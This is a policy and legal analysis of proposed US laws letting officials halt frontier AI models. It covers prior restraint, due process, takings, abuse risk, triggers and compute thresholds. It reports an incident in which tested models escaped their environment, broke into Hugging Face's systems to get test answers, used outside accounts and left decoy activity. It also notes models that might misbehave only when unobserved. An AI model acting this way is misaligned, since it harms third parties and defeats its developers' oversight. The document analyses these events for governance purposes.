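A prior restraint is a government order that stops people from expressing something, rather than penalizing them afterward. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the test from that case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government rarely meets that test. In 1979 a federal judge did block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material.

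Will Duffield of the Cato Institute had this doctrine in mind when he called the Center for AI Policy's permit system "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional". Mowshowitz replied that critics like Duffield cry wolf at every bill, and wished somebody would say which bills a court would strike down.

The case against a power to halt models depends partly on whether a model is speech. Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argues in *AI + 1A* (2026) that its outputs are, because readers have a right to receive information whoever or whatever produced it. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 1959 it overturned the conviction of a bookseller who had stocked an obscene book, because booksellers who feared prosecution for every title would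 stock fewer lawful ones. "Force the intermediary to self-censor, and you censor the public," Barthold writes. He adds that a developer makes editorial choices, much as a newspaper does, when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over a chatbot that her son had talked to just before he killed himself. The judge, one of the first to consider whether a chatbot's words are speech, would not accept at that early stage that they are, and let the case go ahead. The parties settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

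Mark and Scher consider separately whether the First Amendment protects a model's training algorithms, weights and output. It probably protects the algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. It probably also protects the text that people produce with a model. But people don't read weights to learn what somebody thinks, and Mark and Scher doubt that weights count as speech.

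Courts have dealt with a similar division in ordinary software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with him on source code, which programmers can read, but left open the status of object code, the version a machine runs. Model weights look more like object code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

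Opponents can reply that an order to stop a training run could restrict speech if people need the weights to read and write, even if training itself is only computation. Ink and paper aren't speech either, yet in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on them that fell mainly on a few large newspapers.

The government's better answer is that it may regulate what a thing does even when the thing also carries speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookshop where prostitution was taking place. In January 2025 it upheld a law that would force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its 170 million American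 users. Barthold thinks the TikTok decision was an embarrassment, but it is a recent and unanimous ruling that Congress may shut off a huge channel of speech for reasons unrelated to what people say on it. But Congress had given the company 270 days to sell, far more warning than an emergency order would give.

An order to stop an agent from breaking into power stations fits these cases well. An order to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen is harder to defend, because the danger comes from what the chatbot says. A court might apply strict scrutiny, meaning the government would need a compelling reason and could restrict no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups, even about resolving disputes peacefully, without requiring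 proof that either group in the case was about to attack.

The FRONTIER Act allows narrow orders but doesn't require the Secretary to choose the narrowest one that would work. The Secretary would still have to explain why the government shut down a whole model when blocking one subject might have been enough. Requiring the narrowest effective order would make the orders much easier to defend.

### How the clauses would fare in court

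The government may sometimes require people to get permission before they speak, as cities do for parades. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect when it does: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden of proof on the government. They recommend that Congress write all four into any approval system for AI, in case a court decides that models are speech.

Section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) does fairly well on three points. It defines the risk, sets deadlines and makes the Secretary justify the order at the hearing. Its weak point is its bar on early court review. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld a customs law on obscene imports only by reading strict time limits into it. Officials had to go to court within 14 days of a seizure, and the court had to decide within 60 more. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has to bring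 the case and must wait for a final order before doing so.

The bill's exception for constitutional claims might save the bill if judges read it to cover individual orders. Congress could add a few words to ensure that reading, and judges could review sensitive evidence in private. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this problem because it lets a company go straight to the appeals court.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would do worse. Courts strike down permit systems for speech when officials can refuse a permit for almost any reason, as the Supreme Court did in 1969 with a parade ordinance in Birmingham, Alabama. The draft comes close to giving officials that much discretion, because its scoring system has no pass mark and lets them weigh an applicant's reputation. If models are speech, Duffield is probably right about the scoring system, although a permit system with definite criteria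 might survive.

The draft's power to seize weights in an emergency raises a similar problem. In *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989), the Supreme Court held that officials could not seize all of an adult bookshop's stock before a court had decided that the books were obscene. If weights are like books, seizing them on an official's word alone would probably be unconstitutional. If they are machine instructions, the main questions are whether the owner gets a hearing and whether the government has to pay.

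Barthold's point about editorial control may matter most when a company tries to get an order lifted. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order must describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, and that might mean retraining the model. The effects of retraining are hard to contain. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. A fix the government demanded for one danger could therefore unintentionally change a model's answers on politics or medicine. Officials could reduce this risk by stating the result they need, such as no working attack code for unvetted users, and letting the company decide how to achieve it.

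### Orders before hearings

Due process normally requires notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before the government deprives someone of property. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), for example, the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might have been at fault.

Emergencies are an exception. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize and destroy food they believed was rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that lets federal inspectors stop a mine at once if it endangers the public. A halt order on a dangerous model is similar, and Mark and Scher expect courts to allow one before a full hearing if the government has evidence of an impending emergency.

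The company must then get a hearing reasonably soon. New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses, under a law that didn't guarantee him a decision before the suspension ended. The Supreme Court found this unconstitutional in 1979. But in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) it upheld a law that could make a suspended bank president wait up to 90 days for a decision. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of 40 days is well under that. The Court has also generally allowed the same agency to investigate a case and decide it, so letting the Secretary rule on the Secretary's own order is probably constitutional, though not ideal.

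The AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable. It provides no hearing on a shutdown order, treats five days of silence as a refusal, and sets no end date. Prompt review by the appeals court would help, but the court would mostly be reading a record the department had compiled without the company. Congress could add a hearing and an expiry date without delaying the first order.

Neither emergency bill rules out another 90-minute deadline. An order under the FRONTIER Act must include a timeline for compliance, but the bill sets no minimum. Some emergencies may require even faster action, but in others a deadline that short may lead a company to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did.

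Due process protects property that a person is already entitled to, so under a licensing law, a developer whose licence the government revokes has a stronger claim to a hearing than one that has never held a licence. Mark and Scher advise Congress to say exactly when the entitlement begins and to let licences expire unless the developer renews them. That would reduce litigation, but it would also give the government more power over the developer each time a renewal came due.

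### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Mark and Scher warn that a developer's investment in a model might support a claim for compensation, but they don't analyse the claim.

Two cases from the Second World War are a useful guide. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners would dig more useful metals instead. The Supreme Court later held that the government owed the owners nothing, partly because it had not taken over the mines. In 1943 the government seized a coal mine to prevent a strike and ran it for several months, and it had to compensate the owner.

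A FRONTIER Act order looks like the gold mine order, because the company keeps its weights and only has to stop using them. The orders are also temporary. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and halting a model for that long would take eleven 90-day orders in a row. A company might still win if an order wiped out most of its value, but it would probably lose.

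Seizure is more likely to cost the government money. If officials took a model's weights under the Center for AI Policy's draft and used them, the government would be in the same position as it was with the coal mine. If officials destroyed the weights because the model was dangerous, the government might owe nothing. In the 1920s Virginia cut down cedar trees that carried a disease that harms apple trees, and the Supreme Court did not require the state to pay the owners for the trees' value. A developer whose model turned out to be harmless would have the most sympathetic claim, but it's not clear that even that developer would win.

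The Sanders–Casar ban on possessing certain models could make those models permanently worthless, but even that might not be a taking. When Kansas banned alcohol in the 1880s, a brewer's buildings lost most of their value, and the Supreme Court held that the state did not have to compensate him.

A takings claim would not defeat a halt power, because it usually ends in a payment and leaves the order in place. Congress could pay more than the Constitution requires. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 revision would compensate innocent parties, and a similar rule could compensate developers after a mistaken halt. Officials might then think harder before issuing an order, though some might also hesitate when a halt is needed.

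### Use against a disfavoured company

Barthold urges both conservatives and liberals to imagine their opponents holding the power. Critics of the Trump administration say they already have an example. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration punished Anthropic for trying to negotiate the terms on which the military could use its models on classified systems. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, report that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told a court that the Pentagon's actions violated the First Amendment because they were intended as punishment.

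The June order on Fable 5 came from a different department and concerned a weakness in the model's safeguards. That may well have been the real reason, but outsiders can't easily tell. The Cato Institute called the evaluation behind the order "obscure, unclear, and debatable". It also argued in July that the risk of retaliation is especially high for AI because people use it to create expressive content (Cato Institute (2026)). An official who wanted to hurt a company whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers could cite a safety test, and the public might never see the results.

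History gives little reason to think a president would give up an emergency power promptly. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because earlier presidents had declared emergencies and never ended them. A declaration now lapses after a year unless the president renews it. By early 2026, presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the Act, and about 50 were still in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it.

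Congress has ended only one of these emergencies, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023, a month before President Biden planned to end it. In 2019 it voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions. The original Act let the two chambers end an emergency without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision made such votes invalid. Since then, Congress has needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

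Courts can intervene, but slowly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 law on economic emergencies did not authorise the tariffs that Trump had imposed under it. By then, importers had been paying some of them for about a year.

The AI proposals reflect the lessons of this record to different degrees. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would require a vote of Congress to continue an emergency past a year, whereas the National Emergencies Act lets a president continue one if Congress does nothing. The FRONTIER Act would let a Secretary keep renewing a 90-day order, much as presidents renew old emergencies, but each renewal would need a new finding and give the company another chance to go to court. The AI Kill Switch Act has weaker limits than the National Emergencies Act because its orders would never expire.

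The FRONTIER Act's best protection against abuse is the clause that makes section 8 the only route for halting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official tried another route, the action would be unenforceable and the company could sue without waiting for a final order. But the clause covers only actions that rest wholly or in substantial part on that risk. An official could avoid it by citing foreign access instead, or a danger that was serious but not yet imminent. A judge might reject that pretext, but the clause would still restrain a vindictive official less reliably than an honest one.

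Outside evidence would help more. The Cato Institute dislikes government licensing of auditors, but it conceded that independent auditors might stop officials from using unfounded safety claims to block companies they dislike. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor's warning can lead to an order, but the Secretary doesn't need one to act. Congress could require an independent technical assessment before any final order. The department could still act quickly for the first 45 days, but an official with a grudge would have to persuade somebody outside the department to continue the halt after that.

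### Delay and mistakes

Wrongly halting a model harms people and organizations that may be hard to identify, such as a patient who would have been diagnosed sooner or a utility that would have found a flaw in its software before a hacker did. Cybersecurity is particularly difficult for regulators because the ability that makes a model dangerous to computer networks also makes it useful for defending them.

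Much of the criticism in 2026 was about delay. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) points out that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while developers often build a model in months. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) says the Food and Drug Administration's approval process has held back promising medicines. That is true, but the same caution kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s, when the drug was causing severe birth defects in Europe.

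These critics were attacking proposals to require approval before release. Their objection applies to a licence like the one in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, and to the approvals that would follow the Sanders–Casar pause. It has little force against an emergency order, which leaves every other model on the market. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, a scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics made a similar distinction, preferring a voluntary review of up to 30 days to "a licensed industry".

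People worried about catastrophe should take seriously an objection to release barriers from Helen Toner of CSET. She told a reporter, in remarks that Encode reproduces, that many of the most worrying risks come from companies' internal use of their own models. More barriers to release would do nothing about that use, and would lengthen the time in which only the company could examine its best model. A power that covers internal use, like the FRONTIER Act's, partly answers this objection, but only if officials learn what the company is doing.

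Officials may also be too slow to keep their own rules up to date. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs White House approval before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. The steps that Mark and Scher list take 208 days, and the White House budget office can take up to another 60 days to review the request. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators. An order to a single company wouldn't need this approval, but routine reporting rules for the industry might. Those rules are supposed to give officials the information they need before an emergency.

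The cost of a mistake depends a lot on how much an order shuts down. Suppose C is the value lost during a halt, L is the harm that the halt would prevent, and p is the probability that the harm would otherwise happen. In purely economic terms, the halt is worthwhile when:

p × L > C

OpenAI's revenue over 45 days, about $1.6 billion, can serve as a rough value of C for a provisional order covering all its models. Revenue understates the loss to people who get more from a model than they pay for it and overstates the loss to those who can switch to a rival.

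| Harm prevented (L) | Probability needed for a full shutdown, costing $1.6 billion | Probability needed for a narrow order, costing $160 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Never worthwhile | 16% |
| $10 billion | 16% | 1.6% |
| $100 billion | 1.6% | 0.16% |

The smallest property loss that the FRONTIER Act counts as a catastrophe is about $1 billion. Shutting down every OpenAI model for 45 days would cost more than that, so it wouldn't be worth doing to prevent a $1 billion loss, even a certain one. But a 2% chance of a $100 billion disaster would be enough to justify it. Officials therefore don't need to be sure of a danger before acting, but they do need some idea of how large it is. A narrow order costs less, so they can issue one on much weaker evidence.

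The FRONTIER Act doesn't require the Secretary to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so the Secretary could halt a model that the company's own assessor had approved as beneficial on balance. Congress could require the Secretary to consider the benefits and to explain why a narrower order would not be enough.

### Objections that better drafting can't meet

Some objections would remain even if Congress made all these changes. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that if the government is all that stands between a laboratory and its revenue, an administration can extract concessions from the laboratory. The institute was writing about vetting models before release, but an emergency power also creates leverage. An official might be able to get a company to give in with a phone call instead of an order, in which case the company would never get a hearing.

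This may already be happening. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI seemed to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The Cato Institute would require officials to publish their communications with AI companies, except for classified and private material. That would expose some of the pressure, but anyone with the power to halt a model could still threaten to use it. Supporters of the bills can fairly reply that the government got its way with OpenAI without them, so rejecting them would not remove the threat. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz makes a related argument for formal procedures that are hard to abuse and apply only to the leading laboratories' biggest models.

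People who fully accept Barthold's view of speech would also reject most halt powers, however carefully Congress wrote them. They could still accept an order to prevent a direct and immediate disaster, since even the Pentagon Papers test could permit one. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "imminent" may also allow an order based on a material chance of later harm, which they would have to reject.

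The most fundamental objection is that nobody can yet reliably tell a dangerous model from a safe one. AEI, a conservative think tank, warns in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that government vetting would create a "false sense of security". If experts can't tell, hearings and deadlines won't help, because the officials and judges will be guessing. But the company will also be guessing when it decides to release the model. This uncertainty is a better argument against trusting an official's approval than against letting an official stop a model that has started to go wrong. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX before it knew why two of the planes had crashed. It had the crashes as evidence, though, while an official worried about a model may have only a test result that the developer disputes.

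## What should trigger a halt

To halt a model lawfully, an official has to show that the statute's condition for a halt has been met. Some proposals use a condition that anyone can check, such as a missing licence. Others use a forecast of disaster, which experts could dispute in good faith for months.

| Proposal | Models covered | What must exist before the government can stop something |
|---|---|---|
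| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | "Sophisticated general-purpose" models and high-risk uses | A missing licence |
| Romney group's framework (2024) | Above 10^26 operations, general-purpose or for listed fields | A missing licence to release |
| Center for AI Policy (CAIP) draft (2024) | From 10^24 operations | A score of 80% on a listed benchmark, a missing permit, or an emergency over national security |
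| S. 5616 (2024) | Above 10^26 operations, general-purpose or for listed fields | A finding that the developer has not sufficiently mitigated weapons or cyber risks |
| CAIP revision (2025) | Developers spending at least $1 billion on training | A missing permit, which depends on an audit, or an emergency |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (2025) | Above 10^26 operations | A developer's failure to take part in testing or hand over material |
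| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Above 10^26 operations | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | More than $100 million of computing | An incident: serious harm, concealment, sabotage of a shutdown, or loss of control |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | From 10^25 operations for the pause; apparently no threshold for the bans | Enactment for the pause; a listed trait for the bans |

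Most of the proposals use computing power or its cost to decide which models the law covers, but only the Sanders–Casar pause would stop work based on computing power alone. Under CAIP's 2024 draft, for example, a developer that passes 10^24 operations only has to register and run monthly tests.

No proposal would halt a model just because it failed a safety test. S. 5616 comes closest, because it would let officials prohibit a model after reviewing the developer's results. CAIP's benchmark rule would stop a model whose benchmark scores are too high.

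A missing licence is the easiest trigger to prove, but it doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. Regulators would have to judge that when deciding whether to grant a licence, and the 2023 framework sets no standard for that decision. The emergency bills, by contrast, have to define the danger in their own text.

### Counting deaths and dollars

Both emergency bills put figures on serious harm:

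| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | At least 10 deaths |
| Money | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | At least $100 million in economic damage |
| Whether the harm must have happened | No, a material risk is enough | Yes |
| Triggers with no minimum harm | None | Concealment, sabotage of a shutdown, loss of control |
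| Events during testing | Not excluded | Excluded |

The AI Kill Switch Act seems to set a much lower bar than the FRONTIER Act, with a death threshold about a fifth as high and a dollar threshold about a tenth as high. But its thresholds refer to harm that has already happened, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act before anyone was hurt.

The bills also count different kinds of harm. Suppose an agent running a chemical plant causes a leak that hospitalizes 200 people but kills nobody. The injuries exceed the FRONTIER Act's threshold but don't count towards the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of ten deaths, though the leak might still qualify under the latter because of its cost or as a loss of control. If an agent causes an outage that costs shops $150 million in sales, the loss is large enough for the AI Kill Switch Act but far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

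California's existing law on frontier models, in the copy on Counsel Stack, has the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act. California uses them to decide which risks developers must assess and disclose, so the worst result of a high threshold is a gap in a report. The FRONTIER Act also uses them to decide whether an official may issue an emergency order. A Secretary who expected a model to contribute to 30 deaths and little property damage would have to find another legal power to act.

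### Words instead of probabilities

None of the proposals specifies how likely a disaster must be to justify a halt. The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act uses the phrase "credible risk" in the framework that officials must consider when writing their rule. CAIP's 2024 draft, as Mowshowitz quotes it, puts a model in the medium tier if it has a "small chance" of acquiring a dangerous capability. S. 2938 would have testers collect data on the likelihood of incidents, but sets no likelihood that would block a release. Press accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill quote only the phrase "could lead to".

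Two Secretaries could apply the same words very differently. One might consider a risk material at 10%, another at 0.1%. By the rough arithmetic in the previous section, shutting down all of OpenAI's models for 45 days is worthwhile if it removes at least a 1.6% chance of a $100 billion disaster. If the chance were 5%, the first Secretary would wait even though a shutdown would be worthwhile. If it were 0.2%, the second would order a shutdown that would cost more than it would save on average.

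Some other regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, do use numerical targets. The commission aims for no more than one accident that damages a reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can estimate that rate because they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has similar records for frontier models, so a numerical threshold in an AI statute would mostly lead to legal disputes.

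The FRONTIER Act allows a middle course, because the Secretary could include a scale of probabilities in any published methods for judging these risks. However, the Secretary is not required to publish any methods.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how these triggers might work in practice. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described how an autonomous AI agent broke in and spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible.

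OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a stronger research prototype that it never meant to release. It ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI attributed this to the models being "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

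The known damage was modest. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with the models it offers to the public, though on 16 July it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It rebuilt the affected machines and reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI later found that its models had also used accounts on four other services. It deactivated the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

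### Whether the bills would have allowed a halt

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited this incident, but their bill might not cover it. The House text requires a covered incident to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a structured test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that OpenAI lost control of the environment when the models got out.

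OpenAI could then rely on "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. If red-teaming means structured testing in a controlled environment, "other structured testing" might well include tests in an uncontrolled one. The government's better argument is that Hugging Face's systems were never part of the test. A judge might accept that, but it's a weak basis for an emergency order.

Even without the exclusion, the government would have to show that the events matched an incident on the bill's list. Neither company reported deaths or anything close to $100 million in damage. Hugging Face's analysts had to separate the attack's real effects from decoy activity. The decoys could count as concealment, since the bill doesn't specify whose monitoring the model must hide from. Breaking out of the test could also count as a loss of control, although OpenAI might answer that the models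 were trying to solve the test, as it had wanted.

The text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face went public, which probably explains the poor fit. Congress could fix this by excluding only tests that stay inside the environment the developer set up.

The FRONTIER Act does better on reporting. A developer must report a "loss of control" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, and this requirement has no exception for tests. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post by an advocacy group, argues that any model that breaks out of its test environment has evaded its developer's control. That is a natural reading, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and the group wants Congress to settle whether it includes such escapes.

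An emergency order would be much harder to justify. The models had carried out a cyberattack and escaped their developer's control, and the bill lists both as ways a model might cause a catastrophe. But the Secretary would also have to find a material risk that a single incident would reach the bill's thresholds for casualties or damage. The Secretary could argue that models able to attack Hugging Face might attack a hospital next. By the time of the disclosure, though, OpenAI could reply that the attack was over and that its customers used GPT-5.6 Sol with the normal safeguards.

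To issue an order, officials would also have needed to know which company was involved. An order under the FRONTIER Act must identify the developer and the model, and one under the AI Kill Switch Act must go to the company concerned. Hugging Face could not have told officials which company it was during the attack. Only OpenAI could have, which is a good reason to require fast reports from developers as well as victims.

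Under the other proposals, the results would vary widely:

- S. 5616 and the Romney group's framework would not have applied to the prototype, since OpenAI wasn't going to release it.
- S. 2938 would have let the Energy Secretary demand the prototype's weights for testing, but not stop OpenAI from using it.
- CAIP's 2024 draft would probably have allowed a halt, because its emergency powers depend on a risk to national security and set no minimum number of deaths.
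- The Sanders–Casar bill would have banned both models if they had the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The incident is close to proof that they did.

This ban gives developers a reason to test less, because a developer that tests for hacking ability may discover that it has a model it can't legally possess. A trigger based on test results works best if developers lose nothing by testing.

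### False alarms and late action

OpenAI had some warning before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes agents gaining administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems while trying to complete security tests. If an official had halted the models over such an incident, OpenAI could have complained that the government was stopping a test that had hurt nobody, even though the same order would have looked wise after the break-in.

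A simple example shows why early triggers produce false alarms. Suppose that five of every 100 frontier models are truly dangerous. A test catches four of those five, and wrongly flags 10% of the 95 safe ones. It will flag about 13 or 14 models, of which only four are dangerous:

4 ÷ (4 + 9.5) ≈ 30%

So about seven alarms in ten would be false, even though the test is fairly good. The 30% chance that an alarm is right would still justify the narrow order in the previous section's example, which cost $160 million and needed a 16% chance of preventing a $1 billion loss. It would not justify a $1.6 billion shutdown to prevent the same loss. Nobody knows what share of models is dangerous. If it were only one in 100, the chance that an alarm was right would fall to about 7%, and even the narrow order would cost more than it saved on average.

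If a second, fully independent test with the same error rates also flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 30% to about 77%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two tests of one model tend to have the same errors. Even so, the gain is a good reason to let officials take narrow action after a first alarm and require new evidence before they continue or go further.

Neither emergency bill lets officials impose a narrow restriction for a lesser danger before an incident occurs. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary choose a narrow order, and a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, but the danger must be just as great to block a few suspicious accounts as to shut down the whole model. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a response proportionate to the incident, so a minor incident could justify a minor restriction, but officials have to wait for one.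 Congress could combine the two approaches by letting a model's conduct, such as escaping from a test, justify a short and narrow order, and requiring a finding of catastrophic risk only for a full halt.

Waiting for harm gives officials the best evidence, but software can do a lot of harm before they have it. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident, and this attack lasted much less than that. A halt order would still have been useful if the models had been free to attack someone else.

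False alarms can also hurt the people defending against an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because the material looked like hacking. The company used a model with public weights instead. An order that disabled a model's hacking capabilities for everyone could obstruct defenders in the same way, so exempting responders whom the developer has vetted would help.

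Triggers based on conduct also depend on reports that may become less informative. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer under pressure to report fewer escapes can train its models not to try to escape, or can accidentally train them to try only when nobody is watching. Officials would see fewer reports in either case. The post argues that today's misbehaving models are easy to catch, and that training against the misbehaviour people detect tends to leave the misbehaviour they miss. If that is right, officials should collect reports now, while they are still informative, and should not treat a later drop as proof of safety.

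Aviation shows how to get those reports without a halt each time. Pilots and mechanics who promptly report a near miss usually avoid punishment, so they have less reason to hide one. The escape to Hugging Face was similar to a near miss. A developer that expected an immediate shutdown after every such report would have a strong reason to describe an escape as something else.

### What compute still measures

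Supporters of compute thresholds never claimed that these thresholds measure danger well. During California's 2024 debate over S.B. 1047, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, called the number of operations "sort of the best thing we have". Operations are easy to count, and other tests could show how useful a model was for a particular task but not whether it was capable enough to be dangerous.

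The threshold works fairly well for comparing models from the same year, when developers use similar methods and the biggest training runs tend to produce the most capable models. It works badly over several years. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, as MIRI estimated in 2024, a dangerous capability that takes 10^27 operations when a law passes will slip below a 10^26 threshold after

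8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

The House text of the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only allows the Under Secretary to raise it. A review at least every two years must determine "whether an increase is warranted". An increase would make sense if ordinary, harmless models began to cross the threshold, which could also happen. But a regulator that can only raise the threshold will sometimes have to leave it too high, which is why the Canary Institute wants officials to be able to lower it.

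A threshold in dollars goes out of date faster, because computing also gets cheaper. If the price of renting chips halves over two years and the compute needed for a given capability falls to an eighth, that capability costs a sixteenth as much. A model just above the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold would then be as capable as one that cost $1.6 billion two years earlier. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct for this in the yearly update. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 revision starts with a threshold of $1 billion.

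All these thresholds also leave out the computing a model uses after it is built. A model can often solve harder problems if it has more time, or if many copies work together. OpenAI reported that its models used "a substantial amount of inference compute" to get out of the test environment. With less, the same models might have failed. Two companies could therefore run identical models with very different risks, and a threshold for training compute would apply equally to both.

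Regulators also have to be able to detect the computing used to train models. In his comments on CAIP's 2024 draft, Jules Robins mentioned Google research suggesting that developers might train a frontier model without gathering specialised chips in one place. Mowshowitz also worried about this, but expected the method to stay inefficient and hard to scale for some time.

Compute is still useful for deciding who must report and submit to audits. A training run above 10^26 operations shows that a company has a lot of money and is probably near the frontier, and an unnecessary report costs such a company little. But compute is a poor reason to halt a model, because two models can use the same amount and differ widely in what they can do and how well their developers control them. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop development of both despite these differences.

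### AI that does AI research

OpenAI's June 2026 policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reports "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, by which it means AI speeding up the development of AI. This could let a developer pass several capability thresholds before regulators had finished studying the first. It would also happen inside the company, so a law that governs only releases wouldn't cover it.

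Only the Sanders–Casar bill, through its list of banned traits, makes a model's ability to advance AI capabilities a trigger in itself. CAIP's 2024 draft is the next closest. Its judges would consider that ability as one of several factors before letting a developer deploy a model, but it would not stop the model automatically.

S. 2938 mentions "automated AI development capabilities" only as a subject for the Energy Secretary's report to Congress. S. 5616, the two Senate frameworks and the two emergency bills don't list it. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control could cover a model that obtained its own weights without permission, but it would not cover one that did research exactly as its developer asked.

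The omission is understandable, because drafters would find it hard to define where automated research begins, as with Casar's "skinny bill." Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could leave such research out of its regular reports on internal use if it saw no catastrophic risk. Congress could require the company to report how much of its research AI was doing. That requirement would be easier to defend than a halt, because the department would have to connect faster research to a particular catastrophe before the Secretary could order a halt.

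## Whether existing powers are enough, and who should hold a new one

Congress might not need any of these bills if the executive branch can already halt a model. In June 2026, an export order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide within hours. Later that month, White House officials got OpenAI to hold back a new model just by asking. Both restrictions ended within three weeks. Supporters and opponents of a new law can both cite these episodes.

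### What the executive can already do

The most useful existing power is over exports. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items, including software and data, that companies may not send abroad, or to certain countries, without a licence. Showing a controlled item to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as exporting it. The department can act quickly by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, as *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) explains. The letter imposes a licence requirement on a particular export and takes effect without public notice or comment. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about selling AI chips to China and Russia.

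But export law governs foreign access to technology, so it doesn't let officials stop an American company from training a model, using it with American staff or selling it to American customers. It also generally exempts software that the owner has published, so it would do little to restrict models whose weights are public.

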